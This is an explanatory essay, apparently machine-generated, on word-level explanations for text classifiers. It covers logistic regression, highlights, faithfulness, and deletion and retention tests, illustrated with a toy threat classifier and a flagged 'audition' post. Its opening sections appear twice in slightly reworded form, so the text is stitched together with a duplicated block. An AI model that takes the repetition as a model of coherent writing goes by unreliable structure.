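# Using word-level explanations to contest a model's decisions

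## Word-level explanations and what it means to contest a decision

A word-level explanation marks or scores individual words in a model's input to account for its output. It usually accompanies the output of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as spam or not spam, praise or complaint, and threat or no threat. When a classifier's output leads to a deleted post or a rejected application, for example, a few marked words may be the only reason the affected person gets. Anyone who thinks the decision is wrong will naturally argue from those words. The strength of that argument depends first on how the classifier uses words.

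### From words to a decision

Logistic regression is a simple and common design, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain step by step in *Speech and Language Processing*. The developer turns a text into a handful of numbers, called features, such as counts of certain words. Training on texts that people have already labelled gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature counts towards the class and negative if it counts against. For a new text, the program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. The sum, z, can be any number, so the program uses the function 1/(1 + e^−z) to convert it to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. If this is above 0.5, the program assigns the text to the class.

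Their worked example is a short film review. It contains three words from a list of positive words (weight 2.5 each), two from a list of negative words (−5.0 each), the word "no" (−1.2), three first- or second-person pronouns (0.5 each) and no exclamation mark. The length term adds about 2.93, which is 0.7 times the logarithm of the review's 66 words and punctuation marks. With a bias of 0.1, the sum is 0.833 and the probability 0.70, so the classifier labels the review positive. The negative words outweigh the positive ones, 10 against 7.5, and without the length term the sum would be −2.1 and the probability about 0.11. The positive label therefore depends on the review's length, which an explanation can't show by underlining a word.

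A person can at least look up the weights in a model this small. Larger classifiers are neural networks, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as something like many logistic regressions stacked on top of each other. These networks learn their own features during training. The effect of a word like "awful" depends on the words around it, so it has no single weight, and somebody has to work out its contribution another way. Developers can also prompt a large language model to label the text, but Jurafsky and Martin warn in the same textbook that such a model may be unable to explain its choice of class.

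A model produces a score, and people choose how that score leads to a decision. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is a well-known example. It scores comments for "toxicity" and, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, for narrower attributes that include insult and threat. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day. Some of the criticisms that Hartmann and colleagues make bear directly on complaints about a flagged comment. A score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 in 100 such comments are toxic, because the scores don't correspond to any real-world quantity. Whoever uses the service picks the threshold, often without recording why. The service also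 scores text without its sender, its target or the conversation around it, so a sentence gets the same score whether it is a joke between friends or a message to a stranger. And it scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that its documentation left out. A commenter whose mitigating sentence came after that point would have been right to say that the model ignored it.

The rest of the argument uses a much smaller classifier with invented numbers. Someone posts "I will kill it at the audition tomorrow", and a platform's classifier flags the post as a threat. The classifier adds each word's contribution directly to the score, without a squashing function, and flags any post that scores above 0.50.

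| Part of the post | Contribution | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "kill" | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| "at the audition" | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| "tomorrow" | +0.10 | 0.80 |

The remaining words contribute nothing, and the full text scores 0.80. The platform then shows the author the post with one word marked: "kill".

### Highlights and attribution scores

The author sees a highlight, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, define as a binary mask over the input, with a 1 for each word presented as important to the decision and a 0 for every other word. The post has eight words, so the mask is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, list other names for a highlight, including "extractive rationale" and, in fact-checking, "evidence". Jacovi and Goldberg avoid "rationale"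 because it suggests a human-like intention behind the choice of words. Researchers expect a highlight to be short and to be enough, on its own, for the prediction. Some add that it should contain all of the evidence for the prediction. By that stricter standard, marking only "kill" is slightly incomplete, since "tomorrow" also raised the score.

An attribution score is a number given to each word for how much it pushed the output towards or away from a class. The middle column of the table lists attribution scores, though a real method would normally score "at", "the" and "audition" separately.

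Developers often make highlights out of attribution scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the usual rule, which is to keep the k words with the highest scores and drop the numbers. With k = 1 the rule gives "kill", and with k = 2 it gives "kill" and "tomorrow". The phrase "at the audition" ranks last, behind even the words that had no effect, because its score is negative. If the developer had ranked by absolute value, it would have tied with "tomorrow" for second place. Because the highlights omit the signs as well as the exact scores, the post's author can't tell a phrase that counted in the post's favour from one that didn't count at all, and may well conclude that the classifier ignored the audition, which is false in the toy case.

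Some models have explanations built in. In a select-then-predict model, one part picks words and a second part decides from those words alone, so we know exactly which words the second part received. Logistic regression on word counts is a simpler example, because the weights that produce the score also explain it. A post-hoc explanation comes from running a separate procedure on a finished model, such as altering the input and recording how the output changes. Users can also ask a language model to name the words that explain its decision. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) tested this by masking the named words and measuring how much the model's probabilities shifted. By this measure, the words the models named were overall at least as faithful as the words human annotators had marked.

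Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against trusting built-in explanations more than others without testing them. Their example is attention, a component of neural networks that assigns weights to the words of the input. Several researchers had treated those weights as a ready-made explanation, until work published in 2019 cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the model arrives at its output.

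### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes how the model reached its output. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two apart. They suggest that the worst outcome may be one in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

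They also imagine a program that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who used this program would make better decisions, because they would distrust the model when the marks looked silly, even though the marks would have nothing to do with how the model works. If that's right, nobody can establish that an explanation is faithful by asking people whether it makes sense to them, or even by showing that it helps them.

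The audition highlight looks plausible because people expect "kill" in a threat. It is also roughly faithful to the toy classifier, where that word contributes 0.70 of the final 0.80. The same highlight would look just as plausible for a classifier that ignored "kill" and flagged any post containing both "I will" and "tomorrow", but it would be false.

Comparing a highlight with the words people marked doesn't show why the classifier made its decision either. Researchers have collected many texts in which people marked the words that support a label. HateXplain, for example, has 20,148 texts for hate-speech classification, each with three sets of marks. As Wiegreffe and Marasović explain, overlap with such markings measures plausibility, so a classifier that gets the right answer for a bad reason could still come with a highlight that every annotator would approve.

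*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines word-level scores as faithful if they predict, within some tolerance, how the output changes when someone changes the input. On this definition, the +0.70 for "kill" is faithful if removing the word lowers the output score by about 0.70. The change must also be of a kind that occurred in the model's training, because otherwise the drop might only reflect how unusual the text is with a word missing.

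Other researchers have proposed other measures, which don't always give the same result. Shanklin and colleagues take three established ones and show that, for any two of them, there are cases where the first scores one explanation higher and the second scores the other higher. They argue that the shared general idea of faithfulness leaves choices open, and that whoever picks a measure has to defend those choices for the setting at hand. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation simplifies, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, a particular task or even a single input. The single input matters most to someone contesting a decision, since a method's good results on film reviews in general offer little reassurance to the author of one flagged post.

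### Contestation, recourse and justification

To contest a past decision is to challenge it as wrong in order to have it revoked or corrected. The user who wrote the audition post contests the platform's decision when she writes to say that she was talking about a performance, threatened nobody, and wants the post back.

She could instead use the same highlight for recourse, which means accepting a decision and learning what to change to get a different one in future. Seeing that "kill" was marked, she writes "I will do well at the audition tomorrow" the next time. If the new words contribute nothing, the toy score is 0.10. This solves her practical problem but doesn't restore the first post.

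*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation by what the person believes about the facts. A rejected borrower who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid the loan and wants to become someone who would, while a borrower who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid it.

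Justification, as Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word, is about the model as a whole: whether an institution has good grounds to use it on everyone it affects. The platform would be justifying its classifier if it published evidence that the classifier wrongly flags few posts, and flags them at similar rates for different groups of users. (People also ask whether the marked words "justify" the outcome. That is a question about one decision, so it belongs to contestation.)

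A good justification of the model doesn't settle a complaint about a particular post. A platform that flags everything above 0.50 accepts that it will flag some harmless posts, and even a classifier with an excellent record can be wrong about that post. Likewise, a poor classifier may correctly flag a real threat. The burden of proof also differs between justification and contestation. Huang and Grote assign justification to developers and institutions, who have the data and expertise, whereas in contestation the affected person has to find the error herself. They add that recourse presumes a cooperative relationship and contestation an adversarial one.

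They make a further point that seems to me to need adjusting for text.

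## Word-level explanations and what it means to contest a decision

A word-level explanation accounts for a model's output by marking or scoring individual words in its input text. It usually accompanies the output of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as spam or not spam, or threat or no threat. When a classifier's output harms someone, for example by getting a post deleted or an application rejected, a few marked words may be the only reason that person is given. Anyone who thinks the decision is wrong will naturally base their argument on those words. The strength of that argument depends first on how the classifier uses words.

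### From words to a decision

Logistic regression is a simple and common design, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. The developer turns a text into a handful of numbers, called features, such as counts of certain words. Training on texts that people have labelled gives each feature a weight, positive if the feature counts towards the class and negative if it counts against. For a new text, the program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products together and adds a constant, the bias. The sum, z, can be any number, so the function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. If this value is above 0.5, the program assigns the text to the class.

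Their worked example is a short film review. It contains three words from a list of positive words (weight 2.5 each), two from a list of negative words (−5.0 each), the word "no" (−1.2), three first- or second-person pronouns (0.5 each) and no exclamation mark. The classifier also adds a length term, 0.7 times the logarithm of the review's 66 words and punctuation marks, which comes to about 2.93. With a bias of 0.1, the sum is 0.833 and the probability is 0.70, so the classifier labels the review positive. The negative words outweigh the positive ones, 10 to 7.5, and without the length term the sum would be −2.1 and the probability about 0.11. The length term therefore changed the label from negative to positive, and underlining words in the review could not show this.

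A person can at least look up the weights in a model this small. Larger classifiers are often neural networks, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as something like many logistic regressions stacked on top of each other. These networks learn their own features during training, and the effect of a word depends on the words around it. "Awful" therefore has no single weight to look up, and somebody has to work out its contribution another way. Developers can also prompt a large language model to label the text, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that such a model may be unable to explain its choice of class.

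People separately choose how to turn a model's scores into decisions. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is a well-known example of a scoring model. It returns scores for the "toxicity" of a comment and, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, for narrower attributes that include insult and threat. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) put its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day.

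Some of Hartmann and colleagues' criticisms apply directly to complaints about a flagged comment. The scores correspond to no real-world quantity, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 in 100 such comments are toxic, and whoever uses the service picks the threshold. The service also scores text without considering its sender, its target or the conversation around it, so a sentence gets the same score whether it is a joke between friends or a message to a stranger. It scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit its documentation didn't mention. A commenter whose mitigating sentence came after that point would have been right to say that the model hadn't scored it.

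In an invented example, someone posts "I will kill it at the audition tomorrow", and a platform's classifier flags the post as a threat. This toy classifier adds each word's contribution directly to the score, with no squeezing function, and flags any post that scores above 0.50.

| Part of the post | Contribution | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "kill" | +0.70 | 0.80 |
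| "at the audition" | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| "tomorrow" | +0.10 | 0.80 |

The remaining words contribute nothing, and the full text scores 0.80. The platform then shows the author the post with one word marked: "kill".

### Highlights and attribution scores

The author sees a highlight, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, define as a binary mask over the input, with a 1 for each word that supposedly mattered to the decision and a 0 for each of the others. Only "kill", the third of the post's eight words, is marked, so the mask is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, list "extractive rationale" and, in fact-checking, "evidence" as other names for a highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg avoid "rationale" because it suggests a human-like intention behind the choice of words. Researchers expect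 a highlight to be short and to be enough on its own for the prediction. Some add that it should contain all of the evidence for the prediction. Marking only "kill" falls a little short of that stricter standard, since "tomorrow" also pushed the score up.

An attribution score is a number that measures how much a word pushed the output towards or away from a class. The numbers below the starting value in the middle column of the table are attribution scores, although a real method would normally score "at", "the" and "audition" separately.

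Developers often make highlights out of attribution scores. The usual rule, described in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), is to keep the k words with the highest scores and drop the numbers. With k = 1 the rule gives "kill", and with k = 2 it gives "kill" and "tomorrow". The phrase "at the audition" ranks last, behind even the words that had no effect, because its score is negative. If the developer had ranked by absolute value, it would have tied with "tomorrow" for second place. From the highlight, the post's author can't tell a phrase that counted in the post's favour from one that didn't count at all, and may well conclude that "at the audition" had no effect on the classifier, which would be false in the toy case.

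Some models have built-in explanations. In a select-then-predict model, one part picks words and a second part decides from those words alone, so it is certain which words the second part received. Logistic regression on word counts is a simpler example, because the weights that produce the score also explain it. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which comes from running a separate procedure on a finished model, such as altering the input and recording how the output changes.

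Another option with language models is to ask the model itself to name the words. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) tested this by masking the named words and measuring how far the model's probabilities shifted. On that test, the words the models named were overall at least as faithful as those human annotators had marked.

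*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) advises against trusting built-in explanations more than other kinds without testing them. Its example is attention, a component of neural networks that assigns weights to the words of the input. Some researchers had treated those weights as a ready-made explanation, until work published in 2019 cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model arrives at its output.

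### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes how the model reached its output. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two separate. They suggest that the worst case may be one in which a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

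They also imagine a program that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because they would distrust the model when the explanation looked silly, even though the marks would have nothing to do with how the model works. If that's right, nobody can establish that an explanation is faithful by asking people whether it makes sense to them, or even by showing that it helps them.

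The audition highlight is plausible at a glance because "kill" is a word people expect in a threat. It is also roughly faithful to the toy classifier, where "kill" contributes 0.70 of the final 0.80. But if a different classifier ignored "kill" and flagged any post containing both "I will" and "tomorrow", the same highlight would look just as plausible and be false.

Comparing an explanation with human markings doesn't show whether it reflects the model's actual reasons either. Researchers have collected many texts in which people marked the words that support a label. The HateXplain dataset, for example, has 20,148 texts for hate-speech classification, each with three sets of marks. Wiegreffe and Marasović explain that overlap with such markings measures plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. A classifier could get the right answer for a bad reason and still come with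 a highlight that every annotator would approve.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness as agreement with interventions, meaning that the scores must predict, within some tolerance, how the output changes when someone changes the input. On this definition, the +0.70 for "kill" is faithful if removing the word lowers the output score by about 0.70. Training must also have prepared the model for changes of that kind, since otherwise the drop might only reflect the oddness of a text with a missing word.

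Other researchers have proposed different measures, which can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness is shared but leaves choices open, and that whoever picks a measure has to defend those choices for the setting at hand. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation simplifies, and that it makes more sense to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or even a single input. Someone contesting a decision to flag their post needs to know how faithful the explanation is for that post, and evidence that the method works well on film reviews in general is of little help.

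### Contestation, recourse and justification

Contesting means challenging a past decision as wrong in order to have it revoked or corrected. The user who wrote the audition post contests the flag when she writes to the platform that she was talking about a performance, threatened nobody, and wants the flag removed.

She could instead use the same highlight for recourse, which means accepting a decision and learning what to change to get a different one in future. Having seen "kill" marked, she writes "I will do well at the audition tomorrow" the next time. If the new words contribute nothing, the toy score is 0.10. This solves her practical problem, but the first post is still flagged.

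Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation by what the person believes about the facts. A rejected borrower who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid the loan and wants to become someone who would, while a borrower who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid it.

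Justification, as Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word, is about the model as a whole: whether an institution has good grounds to use it on everyone it affects. The platform would be justifying its classifier if it published evidence that the classifier wrongly flags few posts, and does so at similar rates for different groups of users. (People also ask whether the marked words "justify" the outcome. That is a question about one decision, so it belongs to contestation.)

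Justifying a model doesn't settle a complaint about how it classified a particular post. A platform that flags everything scoring above 0.50 accepts in advance that it will flag some harmless posts. Even a classifier with an excellent record can be wrong about the post in question, just as a poor one can be right to flag a real threat. The burden of proof also differs. Huang and Grote assign justification to developers and institutions, whereas a person contesting a decision has to find the error herself, possibly against the institution's wishes.

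One of their points needs adjusting for text, because an author can change every word she writes. They observe that recourse needs features a person can change, such as work experience, while a challenge tends to rest on features she can't easily change, such as race or age, so a single explanation won't serve both purposes. In text, a highlighted word such as "kill" is both the obvious thing to reword and the obvious thing to argue about. A platform that presents the highlight as a writing tip may steer people with a good complaint towards rewording instead of contesting the decision.

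The author is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, and the most obvious person to contest it. Reviewers, such as moderators, caseworkers or judges, can also contest it when they check the model's output before or after it takes effect. Perspective API lists helping moderators among its uses. A moderator who opens the audition post and sees "kill" marked can overrule the flag before the author complains. If the moderator keeps the flag, though, the author's task gets harder. Huang and Grote limit their account to fully automated decisions because, when a human makes the final decision, the affected person also needs to understand how that human interpreted the model's output.

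Decisions are also contested by opposing parties in a proceeding, who argue before someone else with the power to decide. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit on the ground that an algorithm screened out people with certain mental health conditions by using personality tests irrelevant to low-skill service work. Proof that a better test result would have got him an interview would have been necessary but not sufficient. The case would also have required showing that his illness caused the low result and was irrelevant to the job.

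Most disputes never reach court, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect the individual and the decision maker to settle them by negotiation. In that negotiation, the person who wrote the audition post has one highlighted word to work with, "kill". Jacovi and Goldberg describe two objections open to her. She can say that the model wrongly ignored something outside the highlight, such as "audition", or that "kill" by itself should never have led to this outcome.

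## The two objections: words left out and words picked out

Jacovi and Goldberg raise both objections in their list of possible uses for highlights. In a dispute, such as a legal one, a person can say "the model wrongly ignored *A*" (the omitted-word objection) or "based on this highlighted text, I would have expected a different outcome" (the selected-word objection).

The other uses on their list are debugging and advice. A developer debugging a classifier knows that it made a mistake and wants to know whether it focused on the wrong part of the text or made the wrong prediction from the right part, because each fault needs a different repair. These diagnoses match the two objections, except that the developer can open the model and rerun it, which the person who wrote the audition post usually can't. People who want advice don't know the right answer. They may trust the model and learn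 from the highlight which part of the text matters, or they may trust it less because the marks fall on commas and words like "the". Someone who contests a decision already has a view about the right answer. She needs the highlight to be accurate about the model, since otherwise she ends up arguing against a decision process that never took place.

Each objection combines a claim about the model with a judgement about the text. Anyone who can run the classifier can check whether "at the audition" affected the score. But people have to debate whether the phrase should have affected it more, since that is a question about English and about threats. Similarly, for the selected-word objection, a test can show that "kill" alone produces the flag, but no test of the classifier can show whether it should.

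### What readers take the marks to mean

Both objections also depend on what the reader thinks a highlight is. Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that someone might read into a highlight. They sort most of these by whether the reader sees the highlight as a summary of the text or as evidence for the decision.

| Possible claim | Summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The marked words support the decision | | yes |
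| The choice of words came after the decision | | yes |
| The marked words are enough for the decision | yes | yes |
| The choice of words didn't depend on the decision | yes | |
| The choice of words came before the decision | yes | |
| The marked words include everything that informed the decision | yes | |
| The pattern of the marks is enough for the decision, whatever the words are | | |
| The marked words explain nothing | | |

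They think people could reasonably hold any of the first six and are unlikely to hold the last two. The readings can't both be right about the same highlight, because the words can't be chosen both before and after the decision. The difference is much like that between a case summary, which should contain everything that bears on the verdict, and a prosecutor's exhibit, which only has to help prove one.

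The omitted-word objection depends on the claim that the marks include everything that informed the decision, which is part of the summary reading only. If the highlight is read as evidence, the author can't infer from the missing mark on "audition" what the classifier did with the word. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the problem with a mixed review of a book holder, which two imaginary models both classify as positive. One model marks only the word "nice". Nobody could verify from this highlight a claim that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision, because words outside the highlight may have influenced the result. The claim looks safer for the other model, which appears to decide from a highlight that summarises the review, but the part of that model that picks the words may already have made the decision.

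People's marks are also a poor guide to completeness. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that the usual instructions encourage annotators to mark a short passage that is enough to support the label, not all of the evidence. In e-SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, annotators had to mark at least one piece of evidence when the sentences contradicted each other. When the sentences neither agreed nor conflicted, annotators could mark words only in the second, so the first went unmarked even when it mattered. A program trained to imitate such marks will probably miss evidence in similar ways.

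The selected-word objection requires only that the marked words support the decision, but it is much stronger if they are also enough for it. If "kill" merely supported the flag, the platform could reply that other words contributed too, and the post's author would have to argue that "kill" shouldn't count towards a threat at all, which is hard to maintain. If "kill" is enough by itself, the platform can't give that reply. The author can then accept that the word is some evidence of a threat and still object that a single common verb, which performers use about performing, shouldn't be enough to get a post flagged.

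Jacovi and Goldberg compare highlights made from attribution scores, like the platform's, to evidence that comes with no assurance that the marked words are enough to produce the decision. The mark on "kill" therefore supports the author's claim that the word counted towards the flag, but little more, and the rest of her complaint needs to be tested.

### Why an unmarked word may still have counted

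The simplest reason is that the word counted against the decision, as "at the audition" did. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, suggest that people expect this kind of explanation to reflect what the model treats as evidence for *or against* a decision. A highlight that shows only the evidence in favour will mislead anyone with that expectation. Similarly, in an example from *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), a model gives a higher probability of positive sentiment to the marked words of a review, "the greatest family-oriented", than to the whole review, so some of the unmarked words must have lowered the probability. The paper calls those words noise, but they could be the most important part of the text to someone who thinks the positive label is wrong.

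A word can also push towards the decision but go unmarked because it misses the display cut-off. Cut-offs often have little to do with the particular text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets and measures for testing highlights, sets the number of marked words for each dataset to the average number that human annotators marked there. Hase and colleagues instead keep fixed shares of the text, from 5% to 50%, and round up. In the audition post, a 10% limit allows one word and a 20% limit allows two, so whether "tomorrow" is marked depends on the limit chosen.

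Repetition causes a different problem. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a review that contains "great" more than once, with only one occurrence marked. The highlight justifies a positive label, but the model may have used another occurrence. The same problem can arise with different words. Jacovi and Goldberg analyse a business story about a fault in Siemens phones, which a model wrongly filed under science and technology. Given only the body of the article, the model chose business. Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline switched it back to science and technology. A highlight with just one of these words would be accurate as evidence but would leave out two others that could have had the same effect.

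Some words matter only in combination. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "I hate women". A good hate-speech classifier shouldn't react to "women" alone, since mentioning a group isn't hateful. But it does need the word, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. An explanation based on each word's effect in isolation would miss "women", while one based on the effect of removing each word would find it.

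Finally, the reason for a decision may be something missing from the text. Wiegreffe and Marasović point to comments that annotators labelled as containing no personal attack. The absence of offensive content justifies the label, but no words can be highlighted to show it. This matters when a decision goes against someone because of what she didn't write, such as when an application is rejected because it mentions no relevant experience. The highlight may be blank or arbitrary even though the model worked as intended.

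### The deletion test and the retention test

Two simple experiments separate most of these cases. The deletion test removes the cited words and measures how far the output moves. The retention test removes everything else and checks whether the output stays the same. DeYoung and colleagues define a score for each:

deletion score = m(x) − m(x without r)

retention score = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full text, r is the set of cited words, and m is the model's score for the class it predicted on the full text. The class stays fixed, so in the audition case m is always the threat score, even if the model would no longer classify the shortened post as a threat. A high deletion score means the model relied on the cited words. A retention score near zero means those words were enough to produce about the same output.

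DeYoung and colleagues call the results "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency". *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses sufficiency so that a higher score is better, and treats any negative underlying difference as zero. Anyone who quotes a sufficiency score in a complaint should check which version it is. A high comprehensiveness score doesn't prove that a highlight is complete, as the audition post shows.

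Without "kill", the post scores 0.10, so the deletion score is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. With only "kill", it scores 0.80, the same as the full text, so the retention score is 0. These results are close to the best a highlight could get, because even an empty post scores 0.10. However, "at the audition" lowered the score by 0.10 and "tomorrow" raised it by 0.10. These effects cancel out in both tests, which makes it look as if only "kill" made a difference.

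Testing the whole highlight therefore can't settle a complaint about a word outside it. The author has to run the deletion test on the phrase she is complaining about. Without "at the audition", the post scores 0.90, so the deletion score is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. DeYoung and colleagues remark that a negative value would be counterintuitive if the deleted words were the reason for the prediction. Here they weren't the reason, because the phrase counted in the author's favour and made the classifier slightly less confident of a threat.

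So the model used the mention of the audition but gave it little weight, and the accurate objection is that it *underweighted* the phrase, not that it ignored it. The other words bring the score to 0.90, and the platform flags anything above 0.50. For the post to avoid being flagged, the phrase would have had to lower the score by at least 0.40, four times as much as it did. The author can argue that the phrase deserves that much weight because a mention of an audition makes a threatening sense of "kill it" very unlikely. Winning this argument would not by itself settle whether the decision should be reversed.

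Anyone who tests a word should delete every copy of it, and preferably close substitutes too, first one at a time and then together. Suppose a classifier adds 0.70 once if "kill" appears anywhere, and a post contains the word twice. Deleting either copy alone leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant, but deleting both lowers the score by 0.70.

### How much a test result proves

A retention test shows that the cited words are enough when nothing surrounds them. *Hard to Explain* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a set of words is a sufficient reason only if the prediction stays the same whatever else the input contains. "Kill" passes the retention test in the toy case. But if the classifier also gave "joking" a contribution of −0.40, a post containing both words and no others that affect the score would score 0.40 and would not be flagged. The author can say that "kill"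 alone was enough to get a post flagged, but she would have to try the word in many contexts before saying that the platform flags every post containing it.

Results also depend on what replaces the removed words. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) acknowledges this about its own formal definitions of sufficiency and necessity, and Hase and colleagues include the replacement step in their formulas. Suppose the tester swaps "at the audition" for "at the recital", and the classifier gives that phrase −0.10 as well. The score stays at 0.80, so the classifier appears to have ignored the audition, when it actually treated two similar settings alike. A neutral replacement is a fairer test of whether the classifier used the setting at all.

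Balkır and colleagues try many replacements instead of one. They blank out random groups of words, have a language model fill the gaps with non-hateful text, and run the classifier on the results. A word's *necessity* reflects how often the prediction changes when the word is one of those replaced. Its *sufficiency* reflects how often the prediction stays the same when the word is kept and others change. The two measures correspond roughly to deletion and retention, averaged over many plausible sentences.

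Their results show why a challenger needs both necessity and sufficiency scores. They trained six classifiers and scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in plainly hateful sentences. In one classifier, necessity was similar for the two words (0.82 for "women" and 0.89 for "Muslims"), but sufficiency was very different (0.29 and 0.81). The same classifier wrongly flagged 2% of neutral or positive sentences about women and 78% of those about Muslims. A deletion test would have shown little difference between the two words, while the high sufficiency of "Muslims" pointed to the fault. If the classifier flagged a user's friendly sentence and the explanation marked "Muslims", the user would have a strong selected-word objection.

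Low necessity can support the omitted-word objection. Another of the six classifiers, trained to detect abuse in general, had the lowest necessity scores for the two group names (0.54 and 0.65). It wrongly flagged 37% of test sentences that attacked objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". Someone whose sentence was wrongly flagged this way could reasonably complain that the classifier gave too little weight to what she was talking about. A classifier with necessity scores of 0.96 and 0.97 flagged none of these sentences. All six classifiers used BERT, an older language model, and the test sentences came from templates, so the percentages are weak evidence about current moderation systems, but the distinction between a word that is needed and a word that is enough applies to newer models too.

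Researchers still use both tests. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies them to hate-speech detection, along with "soft" versions that weaken words in proportion to their importance instead of removing them. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) explains that the soft versions are meant to keep the altered texts closer to those the model normally receives.

For real models, it also helps to compare a deletion with the deletion of random words. In ERASER's set of short sentence pairs, which average 16 words or word fragments, removing words in random order lowered one model's score by 0.081 on average. Removing the words that its attention weights ranked highest lowered the score by 0.105, not much more. In a text as short as the audition post, a drop of 0.10 after a deletion might therefore mean very little. *J-Miner* (2026) makes this comparison in its experiment on classifiers made from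 a small, recent language model. It extracts simple rules from each classifier, uses them to choose words to delete, and predicts whether the score will rise or fall. Its predictions were right more often than those for random deletions in all six tasks, by 12.45 percentage points on average. This is decent evidence that the chosen words tended to matter, but an average over thousands of texts can't establish that a particular word mattered in a particular post.

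The toy classifier has none of these complications because every word makes a fixed contribution. Its results for the audition post can therefore be matched directly to what the author might say.

| Objection | Testable claim | Test | Result for the audition post |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model ignored 'at the audition'" | Removing the phrase leaves the score unchanged | Deletion test on the phrase | False: the score rises from 0.80 to 0.90 |
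| "The model underweighted 'at the audition'" | The phrase lowers the score, but by less than the 0.40 needed to avoid the flag | Deletion test on the phrase, then argument about the right weight | The phrase lowers the score by only 0.10 |
| "The post was flagged because of 'kill'" | Removing the word brings the score down to 0.50 or less | Deletion test on "kill" | True: the score falls to 0.10 |
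| "'Kill' by itself shouldn't be enough" | The word alone scores above 0.50 | Retention test on "kill", then argument about what the word justifies | The word alone scores 0.80, so it is enough for the flag |

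## Models that select words first and decide from them

The author of the audition post needed those tests because the platform's classifier read the whole post and the platform picked a word to show her afterwards. A select-then-predict model seems to make most of the testing unnecessary, because the part that decides (the predictor) receives only the words that the other part (the selector) has picked. Jacovi and Goldberg write the whole model as

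m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

where x is the text, m_s is the selector, which outputs a mask, m_p is the predictor, and ⊙ blanks out every word with a 0 in the mask. If the selector outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 for the audition post, the predictor receives "kill" and seven blanks. The platform can show the mask itself as the highlight. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call the advantage "certification of exclusion": no unselected word can contribute to the prediction.

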